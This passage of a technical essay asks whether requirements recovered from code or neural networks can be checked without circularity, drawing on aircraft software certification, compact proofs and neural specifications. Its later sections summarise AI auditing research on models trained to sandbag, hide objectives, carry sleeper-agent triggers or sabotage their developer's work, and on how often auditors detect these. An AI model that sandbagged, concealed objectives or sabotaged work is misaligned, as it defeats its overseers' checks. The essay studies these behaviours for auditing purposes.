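for the recorded inputs. The current version is correct if *M*₁(*x*) = *I*(*x*), where *I* is again the intended rule. A pass establishes this only for inputs on which the old version was already right. It is still useful to know that nothing has changed, and engineers can compare successive versions of a trained model for the same reason.

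A failure shows that the behaviour changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) therefore defines a separate oracle for each version of a program, which determines whether a given test should pass on that version. After the threshold has been corrected to 70, the old test at 72 should fail. The paper adds that engineers and users may disagree about whether a test should pass. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), from work at Meta, notes that new features have no earlier output to compare with, and that even for old features somebody has to decide which parts of the earlier behaviour matter.

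People can turn a recorded output into a test of correctness by checking it against something other than the program. Charoosaei and colleagues advise developers to compare each expected value with the specification or the description of the change, and they suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault instead of discarding it. A reviewer who followed this advice would have to ask the engineers whether the alarm should stay silent at 72.

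## How aircraft certification treats requirements recovered from code

Aviation companies often have finished code that they want to use in aircraft, such as an operating system or a library of mathematical functions, but no written requirements that would satisfy a regulator. Regulators have allowed them to write the requirements by studying the code. Engineers have therefore had to work out what people must add to a recovered design before it can support a claim of safety.

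### A permission and the worries about it

DO-178B, published by the American non-profit RTCA, was the main guidance for software on civil aircraft for about two decades from 1992. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, to E, where a failure does not affect the aircraft's operation. The level determines which objectives the developers must satisfy. Requirements come in layers. System requirements cover what the aircraft's equipment must do, high-level requirements cover what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.

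DO-178B does not prescribe the order of this work. Its section 12.1.4d lets developers use reverse engineering to regenerate "software life cycle data" (requirements, designs and other records) when these are missing or inadequate. Some companies took this as permission to produce the paperwork at the end. Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, objected that reverse engineering must not only generate documents but also assure that they are correct and that the software does what the system requires.

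In June of the same year, the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, published its concerns in a position paper, CAST-18. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) lists seven of them. Three are about planning the work, justifying it and dealing with the authorities, and one is about interfaces between components. The other three are directly relevant to circularity: complex and poorly documented code, difficulty in abstracting from the code and tracing requirements to it, and lack of access to experts and the original developers.

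The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then paid for a study by Verocel, a company that prepares certification evidence, and a partner firm. When Verocel (2009) announced the contract, the partner's chief scientist said that the industry misunderstood the guidance and did not apply it uniformly. Andersen and Romanski's *Verification of Safety-critical Software* gives a more basic reason for the study, a worry about circularity: reverse engineering "might simply restate what the code was doing" without determining what it should do.

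The study's final report, *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), is research and not FAA policy. DO-178C had already succeeded DO-178B in December 2011, and it broadened the definition of reverse engineering to cover developing any higher-level software data from existing software data. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that the new edition keeps section 12.1.4, on upgrading older software. Under the FAA's *AC 20 115D* and its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants can use DO-178C to show compliance and should satisfy every objective for their software's level. Requirements written after the code therefore have to meet the same objectives as those written before it.

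Developers have continued to use the method. For example, *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014) proposes a way to produce missing records for third-party libraries. CAST-18 has less standing than it once had. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group has been inactive since October 2016 and its position papers were never policy or guidance. The same page says the FAA has removed the links to the old papers.

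### From frozen code to expert review

Romanski and colleagues define reverse engineering by where the information comes from. Engineers are reverse engineering if they look at the code while they write its requirements, but not if they write the requirements without seeing the code, even when it already exists. The experiments on test generation compared much the same two conditions, and the tests written without seeing the code caught more faults.

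The process that Romanski and colleagues propose has these steps:

1. Engineers freeze the code by recording an exact version, which nobody may change without a tracked request.
2. They write low-level requirements from the code and from any specifications or descriptions that happen to exist.
3. They review the code and the requirements separately, checking each for internal consistency and against written standards.
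4. They compare the code with the requirements. A mismatch may be a mistake in either.
5. They repeat the work one layer up, writing high-level requirements from the low-level ones.
6. Subject-matter experts judge the highest-level requirements against what the system needs.

Engineers file a problem report whenever something looks wrong, without waiting for the formal review. For example, an engineer writing requirements for a function that receives the address of a value may require it to check that the address is valid, then notice that the code makes no such check. The engineer reports this as a fault in the code. An interpretability researcher who found a mismatch between a model and its description would normally correct the description instead.

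A subject-matter expert knows what the product is required to do and can judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. The expert may work from the system requirements, the specification of a similar system, or a mental picture of how the product should behave. Ordinary development starts from this knowledge, so it does not need a separate role for the expert. Romanski and colleagues argue that reverse engineering has to make the role explicit because it starts from the code.

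An example from Romanski and colleagues shows why the last step is hard. A system requirement forbids reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, when there is no weight on the wheels. The requirement recovered from the code is that a signal called REVERSE THRUST shall be true when bit 7 at a certain memory address is zero. To compare the two, a reviewer must find out whether "true" means reverse thrust is blocked or allowed, and whether zero means the wheels are carrying weight. If the reviewer gets exactly one of these backwards, software that permits reverse thrust in the air and blocks it on the runway will look correct. Romanski and colleagues fear that the person writing the requirement will assume the code is right because it seems to work, and that the reviewer will then assume the same.

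### What recovery cannot assure

Engineers who recover requirements start from code rather than a trusted document, and they may have little or no idea whether that code is correct. If they have only the code of a mathematical library, they may not even know which functions it was supposed to include. Romanski and colleagues therefore concede that the recovered layer can be assured only as a "faithful representation" of the layer below. Engineers have to establish separately whether it is complete, wanted or correct.

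A system's real intent can differ from the intent that engineers perceive in its code. Rugaber's *Domain Analysis and Reverse Engineering* compares someone who knows only a program's structure to a reader who knows grammar but cannot follow an essay.

Verocel recovered requirements for a library that supports programs in the language Ada, and the FAA approved the library for software up to Level A on the Boeing 787. However, according to a Verocel paper on the library's elementary functions, which usually include sines and logarithms, reverse engineering "does not allow us to deduce a precision requirement" for them. Engineers can measure how accurate a sine function is, but they cannot tell from its code how accurate it needs to be.

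The engineers based the high-level requirements on the Ada language's reference manual and on a published profile of the features the library supports. They recovered only the software's architecture and low-level requirements from the code, and the library's developers, AdaCore, reviewed the results. Checking the library against the high-level requirements was not circular, because the reference manual could be right where the library was wrong.

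Recovering requirements from code can also hide a fault that ordinary methods would find. Programmers sometimes add code that records what a program is doing while they debug it, then forget to take it out. Certification engineers normally look for code that no requirement covers, which Andersen and Romanski call dead code. They remove it, or add a requirement if the function is needed. But an engineer who recovers requirements from everything in the program may write one for the forgotten code too. Tests based on that requirement will pass, and the code "will no longer appear as dead code", as Romanski and colleagues put it. Romanski and colleagues still expect reviewers to catch it, since such code is usually simple and often has comments beside it.

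Missing functions are even harder to detect in requirements recovered from code. Romanski and colleagues imagine a system that needs to signal red for a warning, amber for caution and green when all is well, but whose code implements only red and green. Someone who recovers requirements faithfully from that code will describe only those two signals. Romanski and colleagues write that a good subject-matter expert would notice at once that amber is missing.

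Code that works can still be dangerous. In another example, engineers fit a door with a faster computer and a more sensitive latch, and the latch now closes again before the door can open. A programmer fixes this by making the software hold the latch open for longer, but tells nobody. The extra current heats a wire and creates a fire hazard. An engineer who recovers the requirements from this program will find a delay that looks deliberate and makes the door work. Under the proposed process, any behaviour that does not trace to a higher-level requirement must go to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because they may know that the wire can overheat.

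### Why the requirements must not repeat the code

Romanski and colleagues would forbid low-level requirements that merely restate the code. Suppose an engineer describes the temperature alarm's program as setting the threshold to 75, comparing the reading with it, and returning true if the reading is at least as high. This description restates the program in English, so an engineer could write it without understanding what the alarm is for. Tests based on it would exercise only the implementation and would be unlikely to find a wrong or missing function.

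A better requirement would state the purpose, for example that the alarm must sound before the equipment gets hot enough to be damaged. To connect this to the code, the engineer has to explain why 75 is low enough, and anyone who looks up the equipment's limits may discover that it is not. Recovered requirements should therefore add something the code does not contain, such as context or a rationale. Romanski and colleagues also warn against too large a gap between layers, which makes it hard for reviewers to check that one follows from the other.

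This rule makes finding a fault more likely, but it cannot guarantee independence. An engineer could write the requirement about damage without looking up the limits, assuming that whoever chose 75 had a good reason. The rationale would then be a guess based on the code.

### Thirteen projects and a survey

Verocel had used reverse engineering for years, and the report draws on its records of 13 projects with about 250,000 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments. About 61 per cent of the code was Level A and nearly all the rest was Level B. The engineers had filed 2,064 reports of serious problems, which either had to be fixed or should be fixed unless someone justified leaving them.

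| How engineers found the problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, mostly while writing requirements from the code | 1,108 | 54% |
| Formal review | 315 | 15% |
| Noticing it while working on something else | 168 | 8% |
| Functional and beta tests | 364 | 18% |
| Checking which code the tests had run | 87 | 4% |
| System tests | 22 | 1% |

The first three rows, which Romanski and colleagues group as engineering judgement, make up 77 per cent of the total. Errors in the code made up 71 per cent of all problems. This is strong evidence that recovering requirements can expose faults, even in code that had been debugged and informally tested before Verocel received it. If the engineers had only transcribed the code, they would have had no reason to report more than a thousand problems.

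Andersen and Romanski attribute the result to engineers "looking hard to determine if the software was doing what it should do". That is plausible, and most projects also came with some specifications or high-level requirements to help them. But the figures do not separate faults that only an expert could recognise from those any careful programmer would notice. For example, a loop that counts from 1 to 10 through a list numbered 0 to 9 is wrong whatever the program is for. Engineers classed only 99 problems, or 5 per cent, as errors in the intended behaviour, which subject-matter experts always checked.

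The shares are also weak evidence on whether judgement finds more faults than testing. The engineers wrote the requirements first and the full set of tests afterwards, so the tests could find only the faults that remained. Verocel also did little system testing.

Romanski and colleagues compare Verocel's results with published figures for conventional development. Verocel found about eight serious problems per thousand lines of code. Romanski and colleagues estimate ten for military software. They take a total of 77 defects of all kinds per thousand lines from a 1997 book by Capers Jones and assume that 13 per cent were serious, a share that comes from his figures for a typical C program. The same method gives about one serious defect per thousand lines remaining after delivery, whereas customers reported no consequential errors in Verocel's delivered software.

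This comparison is uncontrolled because the programs were different, Verocel graded severity in its own way, and its code arrived with some faults already removed. A fair test would have one team recover requirements from a program while another wrote them without seeing it, and then count the faults each team found. Romanski was Verocel's president when the study began, and the sample contained only projects that had won approval. The two case studies the report uses to validate its process were Verocel projects that authorities had already accepted, so they show that the process resembles accepted practice, but not how many faults it would miss.

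One of those case studies still shows how a fault came to light. A customer had built two programmable chips for a military aircraft, but its written requirements were inadequate, so Verocel recovered detailed ones from the chips' code. The code was written for one signal to arrive before another. If both arrived together, it treated them as if they had come in the right order. This worked in the laboratory, but Verocel's engineers knew that temperature and small differences between components could shift the timing, and they asked for a safety margin. The customer was reluctant to change something that worked, and Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the customer dealt with the problem. The engineers objected because of what they knew about electronics, since a faithful description of the code would have recorded its treatment of simultaneous signals as normal behaviour.

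The report also includes a 2010 survey with 162 respondents on software. About 30 per cent were regulators or engineers who approve software on their behalf, and the rest worked in industry. Sixty-three respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering, and they knew of only one such project that had failed to win approval. But 18 per cent of those who approve software said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering. Romanski and colleagues consider experts on the product's purpose critical, but only about 60 per cent of the developers had access to such experts while recovering requirements.

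Of the 47 engineers surveyed on whether these projects had more problems than others, 27 said about the same, 13 said more and 7 said fewer. Romanski and colleagues admit that the question was unclear, because "problems" could mean faults in the software or difficulties with the method. The survey is good evidence that the practice was common and that authorities usually accepted it, but poor evidence about safety, since approval doesn't show that the requirements were right.

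Heimdahl and colleagues, whose report the FAA also sponsored, are less favourable to reverse engineering. They describe it as labour-intensive and judge that it usually gives worse results than other ways of analysing safety and security, but they offer no measurements to compare with Verocel's. Still, both reports call for a well-planned process, and neither suggests that a faithful description is enough.

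### Who would be the expert on a feature

Romanski and colleagues wrote about ordinary code and programmable chips, which people had designed. To apply the same process to the pedestrian detector, engineers could freeze its weights, describe its features and circuits, review the descriptions and compare them with the network. Those steps would show that the descriptions are faithful to the network, but the engineers would run into difficulty when they needed an expert.

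In the aviation process, a team of experts has to cover both what the product must do and how its code works. For the detector, the team could easily find people who know about roads and can say that it must not overlook wheelchair users. Romanski and colleagues suggest that the expert on the code could be its original programmer. The alarm's programmer might explain the number 75 or admit that there was no good reason for it, and either answer would help. (The programmer might also have misunderstood what the alarm was for, in which case the expert and the code would share the mistake.) The team could not find an equivalent expert on the detector's weights, because nobody chose them.

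Interpretability researchers may know better than anyone what a feature does, but they learned it from the network. In aviation terms, they write the recovered requirements, and someone else still has to judge those requirements. The two-chip project came close to this situation. The customer's expert left partway through, and the replacement knew the system less well. By then Verocel's engineers had "mastered much of the intent" of the design and could partly fill the gap. But they also had the specifications of every device the chips connected, the customer's high-level requirements, and access to people who understood the whole system. Without these, they would have learned mainly what the chips did.

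Sometimes an expert on the product can judge an internal feature directly, without knowing anything about neural networks. If the researchers report that the detector adds up signals for upright shapes and pairs of legs, a road-safety specialist may see the problem with wheelchairs as quickly as the aviation expert sees that amber is missing. The aviation process carries over best in cases like this, but they depend on the researchers giving the feature an accurate name that other people understand, because a specialist who reads only that the network has a "pedestrian feature" will probably approve it.

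Who writes the descriptions matters too, because Verocel's engineers found more than half of the serious problems while writing them. Heimdahl and colleagues warn that automating manual work may reduce "collateral validation and verification", the checking that skilled engineers do in passing, though the effects are not well known. A language model that names a network's features might identify one that is unsuitable for its task, but the experiments on test generation give little reason to rely on this. To get the benefit Verocel reported, a team would have to give the model the detector's purpose and prompt it to look for faults as well as names.

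### Tracing a feature to a requirement

If certification engineers cannot trace a low-level requirement to a higher one, they treat it as a derived requirement and pass it to the safety assessors, as they should have done with the delay in the door latch. Tracing works because designers gave each part a definite share of the job.

The features for legs and upright shapes both contribute to the requirement that the detector report any person within forty metres. A feature for vertical edges may also contribute, while helping the network recognise lamp posts too. Engineers could link every feature to this one requirement, and all the links might be accurate, but they would not show whether anything was missing, because nobody has decided what share of the task each feature should perform. People have to break down a system requirement this broad before they can trace an internal part to anything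 useful.

The alternative is to treat every feature as a derived requirement and send it for a safety assessment. An assessor would have to work out what could happen on the road if the feature responded wrongly, which depends on what many other features did at the same time. A team might manage this for a few important features, but could hardly do it for the very long lists that sparse autoencoders produce. The engineers also could not remove features that seemed to serve no requirement, as they would remove dead code, because those features may still help the detector find people.

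Some mechanisms will resemble nothing a person would have designed, but an expert can still judge some of them. For example, a mathematician can check the sines and cosines in the modular-addition network, because the definition of modular addition is exact and does not depend on the network. The expert needs a requirement precise enough to test the mechanism against, but does not need experience with similar mechanisms.

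For the pedestrian detector, there is no such definition. Suppose it relies partly on a feature that responds to an unnamed mixture of textures and shadows. Even if the researchers describe the feature's arithmetic perfectly, a road-safety specialist has no basis for saying whether a detector ought to use it. The researchers could add a rationale, perhaps that people tend to cast shadows of a certain kind, but this would be their guess, not a reason that anyone had for putting the feature there. The specialist can still object when the detector misses people, but that is a judgement about its behaviour and doesn't require a recovered design.

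## Uses of a recovered design that are not circular

A road-safety specialist who objects that a detector misses people judges it by a standard from outside the network. A recovered design can help with that kind of judgement, as long as it does not also supply the standard. Suppose the makers of the equipment that the temperature alarm protects also require the alarm to sound at every reading of 90 or above. An engineer could test all ten of those readings. But an engineer who knows from the recovered design that the model compares each reading with 75 can check them all at once, because every reading from 90 up is also above 75. This check isn't circular, because the makers chose 90 without looking at the model. The same reasoning fails for the original requirement, "70 or above", because 70 is below 75, and so the engineer finds the fault.

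### Shorter proofs of a stated requirement

The first premise of the engineer's argument is that the model does what the recovered design describes. The second is that anything that does this meets the requirement. Faithfulness tests support only the first. Checking the second means comparing the design with a requirement that people have stated separately, and the premise can turn out to be false.

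*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argument to real, though very small, transformers. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. The standard of correctness is the ordinary meaning of "largest", which does not depend on the models. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

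The aim was to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number. If *C*(*M*) is a number calculated from the weights of model *M*, and *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proof has to establish that

*C*(*M*) ≤ average of *f* over all sequences.

A mathematical argument shows that the guarantee holds for every model of the same architecture, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false. The same is true in Wu and colleagues' later work on rearrangements.

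The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it soon becomes impossible for larger models and longer inputs. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered the models. They found that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next lower one, and then copies whichever number it attends to most.

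One shorter proof uses how the model's parts combine. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four, so most cases don't need to be checked. Still shorter proofs use the finding about attention. Because the model mostly ignores small numbers, these proofs can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them without weakening the guarantee much.

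| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a model can improve a proof about it. A crude proof adds the worst case for one part of the model to the worst case for another, even if no single input could cause both. If researchers know that one part hardly varies with one of its inputs, they can avoid much of this overestimate, and here that doubled the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. Among the short proofs, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the simplified account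 more closely, so faithfulness has a practical use here that it lacks when the recovered design is the standard.

When these proofs fail, they guarantee too little. A model proven to be right at least 70.2 per cent of the time may actually be right almost always. The gap arises because the proof has to assume that everything the researchers have not explained causes as much error as possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a model's matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the three small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

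Later work has not solved this problem for larger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on its accuracy and simplicity, but somebody had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a procedure for building one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single list of features. Let *ε*ₗ be a limit on the gap between the description and the network after layer *l*, *K*ₗ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *τ*ₗ the error that the description adds at that layer. Then

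*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ*ε*ₗ₋₁ + *τ*ₗ.

If every layer could double a difference, a gap of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if the description added no further error. On a small model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave meaningful limits within a single layer of one type, but none for the whole model.

Gross and colleagues say the method can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. The pedestrian detector's task has no such specification, so the method would not cover it even with much better limits.

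### Words for a requirement

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, remark that writing a proper specification in terms of raw inputs is no easier than programming a solution directly. For example, someone who could define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels could program a detector without training a network. But a trained network may already contain features that respond to roughly the right things, and people can use those features as terms in a requirement.

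Suppose the researchers find a feature that responds to a seated figure above wheels. The road-safety specialist could require the detector to report a person whenever this feature is strongly active. A formal verifier could search for internal states that violate this rule, and it might find some, because the rule came from the specialist rather than from the network. A pass supports the claim that the network connects the feature to the report as the specialist wanted.

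A requirement written in terms of a recovered feature supports a claim about wheelchair users only if the feature responds to wheelchair users. If it responds to half of them, the network could satisfy the requirement and still miss the other half. If it also responds to shopping trolleys, the requirement would oblige the car to treat trolleys as people. The network might also have no such feature, which is quite likely if it has learned to detect people by their legs. The specialist may therefore be unable to write the requirement using the network's features in the very cases where the network fails.

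Labels can mislead even when researchers choose them carefully. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, some of which were sandbagging, meaning that they underperformed on tests to hide what they could do. The team also gave models harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team looked for the sandbaggers, partly with "deception" probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless habits also set them off. A requirement that the deception signal stay low would therefore have rejected honest models that had these habits.

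Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *AuditBench* when they tried to make models more candid. They took the average difference in internal activity between honest and dishonest answers and added this direction to the models' activity while the models were writing. The models then often admitted to faults they did not have, so "honesty" is not an accurate name for the direction.

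A label may also identify a feature's topic without showing what the feature does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code because of the names `max` and `min`, and the error almost vanished when the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`. Giving the agent feature labels, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) did not improve its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6 per cent of the time.

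The features may also change if the sparse autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known problems of the method. A team that writes requirements in terms of these features therefore has to fix one set and test each label on examples chosen by people who know the subject. For the wheelchair feature, this means photographs of many kinds of wheelchair user, not just the images that activate the feature most.

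### A baseline for new versions and unfamiliar inputs

A recovered design can also serve as a record of how an accepted version worked, much as a regression oracle records what a program did. Suppose engineers retrain the pedestrian detector on more night-time images. Its answers on the old test images stay the same, but the design recovered from the new version shows that it now relies heavily on reflective clothing. Output tests would miss this change until the detector encountered a pedestrian in dark clothing. The new version is being compared with the old one, which deserves trust only if people had good reasons for accepting it, such as road trials.

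Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends it for finding changes that nobody thought to test for, and extends it to models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder trained on two models tends to find the features they share, but engineers mostly need to find the features that only one model has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the feature list for these differences. In tests on ten models altered by narrow extra training, it found a relevant feature for all ten, while the best earlier method tested succeeded on six.

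A comparison needs a suitable earlier model, which may not exist. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that interpretability tools generally gave their strongest results when they could compare a model with its original, but pointed out that many leading models have no natural reference for such a comparison.

The baseline may be faulty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, its developer, and used two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor scored all five for bad behaviour. Only one saboteur stood out, because the benign versions also behaved worse than the model Anthropic had released. If they had behaved as well as the released model, the scores would have exposed all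 three saboteurs. A human auditor identified all five models correctly, but only by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The automated auditor scored behaviour, but comparing features would have the same weakness. If the old and new pedestrian detectors both rely on legs, the comparison shows no change.

Engineers can use the same record to detect unfamiliar inputs. If certain features normally occur together, a monitor can flag an input for which they don't. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that unusual interactions might expose sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. If the images used to make the record included no wheelchair users, a monitor on the pedestrian detector might flag a wheelchair user as unusual, and the car could slow down as a precaution. But if those images included many wheelchair users whom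 the detector missed, the monitor would classify missing them as normal.

### Evidence about a prohibited objective

People can also decide what a model must not contain before anyone looks inside it. If a company prohibits concealed objectives in its model and researchers then find one, the model has broken a rule that did not come from the model. To find out how well this check works, researchers need models that are known to break the rule.

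Marks and colleagues set up such a test in 2025. One team trained a language model to have a hidden objective, getting high scores from the reward model (a program that scores answers during training), and to keep that objective secret. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four found it. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders. Because the first team had planted the objective, it could check the others' answers without relying on anyone's interpretation of the network.

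People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were crucial to success. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, so the figures may overstate their ability.

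For AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of training it in with two methods of discouraging the model from confessing it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

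With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool had a second language model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, and raised the rate to 58 per cent without looking inside the target. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The tools could still help a lot in particular cases. For example, the agent noticed that one model was sceptical of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without a sparse autoencoder and 8 of 16 with one.

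If auditors find a prohibited objective and then confirm it in the model's behaviour, that is strong evidence against the model. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence in its favour. Suppose a model has a 0.30 chance of having a hidden objective, the same chance of a defect as in the alarm calculation. If an audit would find 58 per cent of such objectives and never raised a false alarm, the chance after a clean result would still be about 0.15. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, which would leave the chance at 0.25. Even these calculations overstate the evidence from a clean result, because an agent that always makes ten guesses never reports one, and the benchmark does not measure false alarms.

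Taylor and colleagues included harmless models in their auditing game, and false alarms were a serious problem. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones. When the auditors could also train the models, which tends to bring out hidden abilities, they classified two correctly.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed a quirk about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had picked it up by imitating those models. Since the models behaved much the same, the difference came from how they had acquired the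 quirk. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because the tools had worked in earlier auditing games, but found no benefit from them on behaviours nobody had planted.

The record of a model's planted behaviour can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds no such behaviour in one of the other six may not have made a mistake. The criteria for a valid test model in *How to train your model organism* (2026) include reliably showing the planted behaviour and remaining about as capable as the model it was made from.

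### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues take the specification from the network's own neurons, an approach they call "neural representation as specification". This looks much more like the original circular check. Their main example is a network that reads handwritten digits.

Each neuron in this network is either on, with a positive output, or off. To find the pattern for the digit 1, the researchers run the network on all the training images that people have labelled 1 and count how often each neuron is on. If neuron *k* is on for *c*ₖ of *n* images, the pattern includes it as

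- on, if *c*ₖ/*n* ≥ *δ*;
- off, if *c*ₖ/*n* ≤ 1 − *δ*.

The pattern leaves out every other neuron. With *δ* = 1, it contains only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1. Lowering *δ* to 0.99 admits neurons with a few exceptions, so the pattern makes more demands and fewer images follow it. The test set has 1,135 images labelled 1:

| *δ* | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
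|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Next, a verifier called Marabou tries to prove that the network will classify every input that follows the pattern as a 1. If *F*ⱼ(*x*) is the network's score for digit *j*, the claim is that

*F*₁(*x*) > *F*ⱼ(*x*) for every other digit *j* and every input *x* that follows the pattern.

Marabou proved this for *δ* = 0.99. The proof covers every possible image that follows the pattern, including 84 per cent of the test images of a 1. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of test images follow their digit's pattern at the same setting. The usual approach, which certifies only tiny changes to known images, covered none of the test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once. They suggest that the pattern could serve as a candidate definition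 of the digit 1 that a machine can check.

The network provides the neurons, their states and therefore the boundary of the region that the pattern covers. The labels provide the grouping of the training images and the name "1", and are also needed to count how many test images follow the right pattern. But Marabou's proof doesn't use the labels. It relates which neurons are on to which digit the network reports, and would still hold even if some of the images in the region looked like a 7 to every human reader.

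The labels still give the method some independence. If the network treated half of the 1s as 7s, the neurons' activations would vary across the images labelled 1, and the researchers would have trouble finding a pattern that was both widely followed and provable. But the method can hide rarer errors. Suppose the pedestrian team applies it to 10,000 images labelled "pedestrian", of which 9,900 show walkers and 100 show wheelchair users. A neuron that responds to legs is on for exactly the 9,900 walkers. At *δ* = 0.99 the pattern includes this neuron, so no image of a wheelchair user can follow it. The verifier may then prove that the network reports a person whenever the pattern occurs, even if the network misses wheelchair users, because the specification no longer covers them. At *δ* = 1 the pattern would leave the neuron out, and the verifier might find the fault.

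In the robustness experiments, Geng and colleagues took seven images from a verification competition for which small changes to the pixels were known to make the network give a wrong answer. They then used Marabou to check only changed images that still followed the right pattern. All seven passed at the largest change used in the competition, and six passed at a change six times as large. The network had not improved, because the altered images that fooled it still exist. Most would look like the right digit to a person, but they fall outside the pattern. An engineer could make honest use of this result by having the system refuse to answer whenever an input follows no pattern, but it would then refuse about a fifth of ordinary digits.

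Geng and colleagues also show a test image that is labelled 7 but fits a pattern for 1, and they blame the label. They may well be right, since they say that such images look alike to people too. But then people have settled the question by looking at the image, and the pattern has only drawn attention to it. Overruling the label just because the image fits the pattern for 1 would have been circular, since the pattern was recovered from the network being checked.

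A sequel, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for the smallest patterns that still allow a proof, because these cover more inputs. Its method can only estimate these patterns for large networks, and verifying the estimates was not yet practical. The paper starts from the observation that a well-trained network has similar patterns for inputs of the same class, but a specification is supposed to help engineers find out, among other things, whether the network is well trained.

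The method is therefore circular as a definition of the digit 1, but not as a summary of how the network treats images that people have labelled. At *δ* = 0.99, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their own digit and 24 follow the pattern for another. These counts are evidence that the patterns track the digits because they rely on people's labels. To extend that evidence to the whole region that Marabou certifies, someone would have to generate new images that follow the pattern for 1 and ask people which digit they see.

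## The independent design that would still be needed

Asking people which digit they see provides a judgement that does not come from the network. People can make many such judgements before anyone trains a network, and writing them down gives engineers an intended design to check the network against. Suppose an online shop wants an assistant, built on a large language model, that talks to customers and may issue refunds. The shop would have to write down the hazards and the safety requirements that follow from them, then the behaviour it requires and forbids. To make claims about how the assistant decides, it would also need requirements on the internal mechanism.

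### Three layers for a refund assistant

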